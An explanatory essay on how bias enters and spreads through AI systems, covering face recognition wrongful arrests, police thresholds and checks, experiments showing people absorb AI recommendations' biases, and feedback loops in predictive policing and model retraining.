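By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests that followed a mistaken face recognition match, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most of the people arrested were Black. The number is probably out of date. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, October 2026) describes further cases in which police treated a possible match from the software as sufficient grounds for arrest, though some of these may already be among the nine.

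The software's mistake was only one step in each case. Police identified Christopher Gatlin from a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Even a recogniser with equal error rates for every group would have been unreliable on such a picture. Police arrested him for assault without corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed a woman who was not pregnant. Watching the footage should have been enough to correct the false match.

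A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills. Her case shows that poor checking can harm people outside the groups with the highest error rates.

Asking a witness to confirm the match is a weaker check than it seems. The software picks people who resemble the person in the picture, so a witness may pick the same innocent person for the same reason. The Federation adds that some officers have made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to agree. Having an officer compare the two faces doesn't help much either, because the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on the hardest pictures.

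### Where the cameras are and whom officers scan

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to flag suspected shoplifters. Staff confronted or expelled customers after false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. According to a 2023 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, about 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but 60% of the stores with face recognition were not. A store in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have it:

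*(60% / 20%) / (40% / 80%) = 6*

At that ratio, non-white neighbourhoods would have had many more false accusations per store even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone. The regulator also alleged that false positives were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and that the company used low-quality images and trained its staff badly. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement that bans it from using face recognition in its stores for five years. No trial tested how much each alleged failure contributed.

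Individual officers can create a similar disparity. South Wales Police let officers photograph a person with a phone and compare the face with custody photographs. According to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), ethnic minority people made up 24% of those whom officers chose to scan in 2025, but about 7% of the local population and 11% of those arrested. Officers were about four times as likely to scan ethnic minority people as white people per head of population, and about two and a half times as likely relative to arrests.

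Arrests may reflect uneven policing, so the second ratio could understate the disparity. The sample is also small, at 257 adults and 14 children. Whatever caused the disparity, the software did not select whom to scan. The force called the disproportionality a concern and said it was reviewing its approach.

### Britain's higher threshold and its reversal

In September 2024 British police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned review that the software for searching the Police National Database suggested incorrect matches more often for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the matching threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches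 returning a possible match from 56% to 14%.

Whatever caused this disparity in the software, it persisted because of an operational choice. The choice was not obviously irrational, since some of the matches lost at the higher threshold would have been correct. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, even a strict threshold missed only about 8% of the people who were in the database, which suggests that most of the lost matches were false. But police pictures are often much worse than the laboratory's, so the higher threshold may have lost more true matches in police use. The forces could have checked by following up a sample of the lost matches, but the published documents do not suggest that they did.

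In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner of the ICO, said that the data protection regulator had learned of the bias only a week earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

More recent figures suggest that the strict threshold was not reinstated. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog by a company that sells face comparison software, reports the inspectorate's finding that police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is far higher than the 14% under the strict threshold, although the two sets of figures may count searches differently.

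### What the police inspectors found

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary published its report on these searches in November 2026. The report confirmed that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, but much of its criticism concerned the people using it. Some investigators did not know that the results were "intelligence rather than evidence", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Others made too few further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, relying too heavily on the results led to "inappropriate investigative action".

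These findings weaken the government's earlier assurance that trained officers would carefully review every result before taking action. They don't show how often the review failed, or whether it failed more often for some groups. An officer who accepts every suggestion passes on the software's disparity unchanged. If officers are quicker to believe a match when the suspect is Black, their review increases the disparity.

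Users also submitted blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces. A search with a bad picture may return nobody, or the wrong person if the threshold is low enough. In Scotland, such searches usually seem to return nobody. Police Scotland searched the national database with 3,813 images in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, and Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes the low match rate to bad pictures. The commissioner also found that a sizeable share of the custody photographs taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face recognition. Better cameras in custody suites would help with this problem, which a more equitable algorithm would not address.

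The inspectors said that no comprehensive law governs the technology, which makes it harder for forces to know what safeguards they need. The government had promised new legislation and an independent watchdog a week earlier, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### Why known cases do not give a rate

It is tempting to divide the nine American arrests by the number of searches and conclude that wrongful arrests are extremely rare. But the number of known cases in any group is a product of several factors:

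*known cases = searches × P(false candidate) × P(arrest, given a false candidate) × P(the case becomes public)*

The share of wrongful arrests involving face recognition that become public may be small, because the person arrested has to be cleared, learn that face recognition was involved, and find an interested lawyer or journalist. Nine known cases would imply 18 in total if half become public, and 900 if one in a hundred does. Poor records make discovery less likely, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch complains that British police do not always log their searches. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but some may have gone unreported, and the reports do not cover people whom officers questioned without arresting.

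The number of face recognition searches by police is also uncertain, because there is no complete national count. About a tenth of American police departments use the technology. In New York, police made 2,878 arrests after using it in its first five years there.

Most of the known victims were Black, but this doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the software either. Doubling any one of the four factors for a group doubles its known cases. The disparity could come from a higher false match rate, more searches for Black suspects, less careful checking, or some combination. NIST's tests make a higher false match rate a likely contributor, but they don't measure how much it contributed to these arrests.

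Live face recognition, which scans passers-by against a watchlist, is better documented. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts by London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct. The ten false alerts amount to about one in 330,000 faces scanned (0.0003%), which is the rate that matters to someone walking past a camera. An officer deciding whether to stop a person needs to know how often alerts are false, which was one in 208.

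According to the force's annual report, eight of those ten people were Black. About one in seven Londoners is Black, so this would be extremely unlikely by chance if the passers-by had resembled London's population. If half of the passers-by were Black, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about 5% of the time. To judge the software, an auditor would therefore need to know the racial makeup of the passers-by, which depends on where the police put the cameras.

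Police could estimate how often searches of stored images cause harm by following a random sample of searches to their outcomes. If 1% of searches led officers to question or arrest the wrong person, a sample of 2,000 would typically give an estimate between 0.6% and 1.4%. Comparing ethnic groups would require a larger sample, along with records of each person's ethnicity and the checks officers made.

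## Experiments on users and the return of biased outputs into data

Suppose a hiring tool ranks men above equally qualified women. A recruiter who reads its rankings comes to favour men too, and the company hires more of them. A year later, the developer retrains the tool on hiring records that include these decisions, so the tool learns from a bias it helped create. The same can happen with pictures. Someone asks an image generator for an engineer and publishes the picture of a man it produces, and another developer later collects that picture from the web as training data.

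The bias grows only if the steps together enlarge it:

*new gap in the data = old gap × enlargement in training × share that people absorb*

If training triples a gap from 2 to 6 percentage points and people absorb half of that, the gap in the next round of data is 3 points. If they absorb only a fifth, the gap shrinks to 1.2 points.

### One turn of the loop in a laboratory

Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people, including one turn of such a loop. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. A neural network trained on these judgements chose "more sad" for 65.3% of new groups.

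Fifty new participants then judged faces alongside the network. They answered first, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers rose from 49.9% "more sad" in a baseline test to 56.3%, and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks. Training had multiplied the original skew of 3.1 points by about five, and participants took on about 40% of the network's skew, so the original skew roughly doubled. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the new judgements, so we don't know whether the skew would have doubled again.

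The network enlarged the skew because the judgements were unreliable and matched the correct answer only 63% of the time. When the researchers used correct labels and switched 3% of them to "more sad", the network's skew was also 3%. When they used random labels with the same slight lean, its output was "more sad" every time. The ambiguous photographs of cooks had the same effect.

The researchers also replaced the network with people, and misled some participants about whose answers they were seeing. Each group had 50 participants. The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the size of the rise in standard deviations:

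| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when it disagreed | Rise in "more sad" answers | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points | 0.84 |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points | 0.49 |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points | 0.29 |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) | 0.10 |

People were much more willing to switch their answers when they believed the other answers came from AI. The lasting change in their own judgement also depended on the answers themselves, because the network's answers were more skewed than people's.

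People absorbed much less bias in another task, in which 120 participants estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated this by 25 percentage points raised their own estimates by 2 points (*d* = 0.28). Estimates rose by 5 points among 50 people who used only that algorithm and used it for longer (*d* = 0.72). An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

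A third experiment tested a social judgement by asking 100 people to choose repeatedly which of six people, one from each combination of three racial groups and two genders, was most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of choices, some participants saw Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, and others saw abstract patterns. Those who saw the images of managers chose white men 32.4% of the time beforehand and 38.2% afterwards, while the share fell slightly among those who saw the patterns (*d* = 0.46 for the difference between the groups). The second round came straight after the images, so the effect may have been brief.

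### Errors that remain after the software is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells, based on which colour was more common. In the first experiment, a simulated AI advised half of the 169 participants. It classified 50 of the 60 pictures correctly and misclassified all ten that had 40% dark cells. Participants with the AI misclassified 2.2 of those ten on average, compared with 0.7 for participants without it (*d* = 0.59).

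Two further experiments, with 199 and 197 people, switched the AI on or off partway through. The table shows how often participants misjudged the pictures on which the AI was always wrong:

| Participants | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
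| Experiment 3: alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, errors halved once the AI was turned off but remained more than three times as common as among people who had never used it. In the third, they hardly fell. Practising alone first did not protect participants, even though 81% of those in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes. The error also spread to new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells. People who had used the AI put these pictures in the category it had wrongly recommended more often than people who had not (*d* = 0.37 and 0.61).

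The effect lasted at least a few minutes and was measured on pictures unrelated to social groups. If it also occurs in hiring, recruiters who have used the tool might repeat its errors when they work without it, so a developer could not break the loop simply by training on decisions recruiters made without the tool.

Warning users that an AI makes mistakes weakens the effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes an experiment with 175 students, some of whom were told that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong. These students misjudged 13% of the misleading pictures while the AI was on, compared with 20% for students told that 80% of the advice was correct and 29% for those told neither. After the AI was turned off, the rates were 7%, 13% and 19%, but these differences were not statistically significant.

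In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased reduced errors from about 30% to 17% while the AI was on, and from about 28% to 14% afterwards. A third, with 243 people, found that even warned participants made more errors than people who never had the AI's advice. Knowing the AI's error rate isn't enough either, since the students who were told nothing about it estimated it at 22%, close to the true 17%, and still followed the bad advice most often.

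### Recruiters with a biased assistant

About 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools say they do not reject applicants without human review, according to a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well such review works. Their 528 participants, recruited online, completed 1,526 usable screening tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, they had four minutes to choose three of five men. Two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, so attentive participants would reject him and have to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

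The "moderate" bias in the simulated recommendations copied the preference for white candidates that the researchers had measured in three embedding models, or reversed it. The table gives the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white men | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white men | 74% | 75% |
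| Moderately biased against white men | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white men | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against white men | 0% | 9% |

Participants adopted a moderate bias almost completely, in either direction. A tool that favoured Black candidates, as some newer chat models do, would presumably pass that preference on to its users too. Kyra Wilson, who led the study, told the university that people accept an AI's bias unless it is obvious. But participants resisted even severe bias very little, following severely biased recommendations about nine times out of ten.

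The design probably enlarges the effect, because participants who must choose between equal candidates lose nothing by following the recommendation. A recruiter who sees a clearly better candidate might overrule it, though ties do occur in real hiring.

Few conditions weakened the effect. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who called the recommendations poor still followed them to some extent. For high-status jobs, recommendations severely biased against white men made these participants about 45 points less likely to favour white men than with no recommendations. The abstract highlights a 13% increase in choices that went against stereotypes when people first took a test of their unconscious associations. None of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so it only weakly supports bias training.

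### Search results and ideas about jobs

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, looked for a link between a country's gender inequality and the image search results its people see. They searched Google Images for "person" in local languages through connections in 37 countries, and three months later in 52. Men made up more of the results in countries with greater gender inequality. The correlation was about 0.5 both times, so inequality accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation between countries. This does not establish a cause, because countries also differ in other ways, such as how many pictures their websites supply.

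They then showed 130 Americans search results for four unfamiliar occupations, such as "peruker" (a wigmaker). The pictures showed either 90% men, as in Hungary or Turkey, or equal numbers of men and women, as in Iceland or Finland. After seeing balanced pictures, participants thought a woman was more likely than a man to do the job 58% of the time, compared with 31% after mostly male ones. They were also about 24 percentage points more likely to choose a female applicant over a male one after seeing balanced pictures.

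Most of that gap came from the balanced pictures, which reversed an existing assumption that the workers were men. The mostly male pictures did not significantly strengthen that assumption in this experiment, but they did in a second one with 137 people. In a third, with 128 people, mostly female pictures again led people to choose more women. The effects would probably be smaller for familiar jobs, because people already know what a nurse or a plumber usually looks like but know little about perukers beyond what they see in the pictures.

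In 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues tested familiar occupations. They first compared the gender balance of the top 100 Google images for each of thousands of social categories with that of Google News text, on a scale from −1 (all female) to 1 (all male). The average was 0.14 for images and 0.03 for text. For the 685 occupations they could match with US employment data, the average was 0.15 for images and 0.08 for the workforce, or about 57.5% men in the images and 54% in the workforce.

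The researchers then asked a representative sample of Americans, 423 of whom finished the task, to search for occupations using either Google Images or Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men. People who had searched for pictures gave ratings 0.06 further from neutral than either of the other groups. The pictures they found were much more gendered than the text the News group found (by 0.42), so only about a seventh of that difference appeared in their stated beliefs. This is a small effect from one session, but people see such pictures every day.

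On a test of unconscious associations three days later, only the people who had searched for pictures still associated men with science more strongly than the control group did. Guilbeault and colleagues treat this as only suggestive evidence that the effect lasts, because scores on that test were less stable between their studies.

### Recording only what the system looked for

A biased decision can also distort the next dataset by determining what people observe. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses this mathematically for software that directs patrols using past crime records.

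Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but the files hold 60 incidents from A and 40 from B. Each day the software sends one patrol, which records one incident wherever it goes. If the software always picks the district with more recorded incidents, every patrol goes to A. After 100 days the files hold 160 incidents from A and 40 from B, so A's share has risen from 60% to 80%. The new records seem to confirm the software's prediction, although the two districts have equal crime.

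Sending patrols in proportion to the records is less extreme but does not correct the error. On average, the next 100 days add 60 incidents from A and 40 from B, so A's share stays at 60%. If A really has 10% more crime than B, a fair share would be about 52%, but A's share climbs slowly towards 100%, reaching about 65% when the records contain 1,150 incidents.

Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to incidents from places where the software was more likely to send a patrol. In the example with equal crime, dividing each district's new incidents by its chance of a patrol correctly gives equal results, 60/0.6 = 100 for A and 40/0.4 = 100 for B. Including crimes that residents report also helps, because these reports do not depend on where the patrol went, but Ensign and colleagues show that they cannot fully remove the problem alone.

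Hiring records have the same gap. A company learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how those it turned away would have performed. If its hiring tool wrongly rejects most women with career breaks, its records will contain few examples that could correct the error.

### Training on a model's own output

Text and pictures made by models can enter training data without first changing anyone's views. Whether a skew then compounds depends on how the model turns probabilities into outputs. Suppose a picture generator enlarges a skew as the recogniser of cooks did, so that a share *s* of women in its training pictures becomes 0.6*s* + 40% in its output. If the share starts at 67% and each new version is trained only on the previous version's pictures, it rises to 80%, 88% and then 93%. If half of each later training set is new real photographs, the share levels off at about 86%. If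 the generator instead reproduced the original proportions, the share would stay near 67%.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) found that bias was more stable when a model's outputs resembled random samples from its training data. Their experiments covered classifying images, labelling people's roles in pictures and writing text. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained many generations of models on earlier models' outputs. Accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups could all decline, even when the original data were unbiased. Choosing representative training examples counteracted some of the harm.

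*Large Language Models as Increasingly Biased Media* (2024) describes an experiment that repeatedly retrained GPT-2 on its own text. The model's right-leaning slant grew with each round, but keeping earlier or real text in the training data reduced the growth. Developers of current models select and mix their data, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a slant would grow in a commercial product.

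Training on generated data does not always make bias worse. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced growing shares of two image datasets with images from Stable Diffusion and trained new models on the results. Bias rose on some measures and fell on others. One possible reason it did not rise consistently is that generated faces were often blurred, which would give the new models fewer clues to gender.

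### The missing study of a whole loop

Separate experiments support the individual steps, but no published study appears to have followed one social bias through the whole loop in a deployed system. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, nevertheless state that the full loop occurs and that biases compound with each generation of models. As evidence that people adopt a model's bias, they cite the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, which did not train a model on the participants' choices. The claim that biases compound also fits poorly with the hiring experiments, in which newer models rarely favour white names, so other changes to the models can evidently outweigh any effect of the loop.

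Wilson's team says more cautiously in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that such loops "can also exist" in policing, education and hiring. Users' clicks may have created a loop in the arrest adverts that Sweeney studied, but she could not confirm it.

A company could test for the loop in its own hiring by hiding the tool's recommendations from a random group of recruiters who had never used it. It would then train one copy of the next version on their decisions and another on the decisions of recruiters who saw the recommendations. If the second copy showed a larger disparity on the same applications, and the difference exceeded the usual variation between training runs, the tool's recommendations would be the likely cause.
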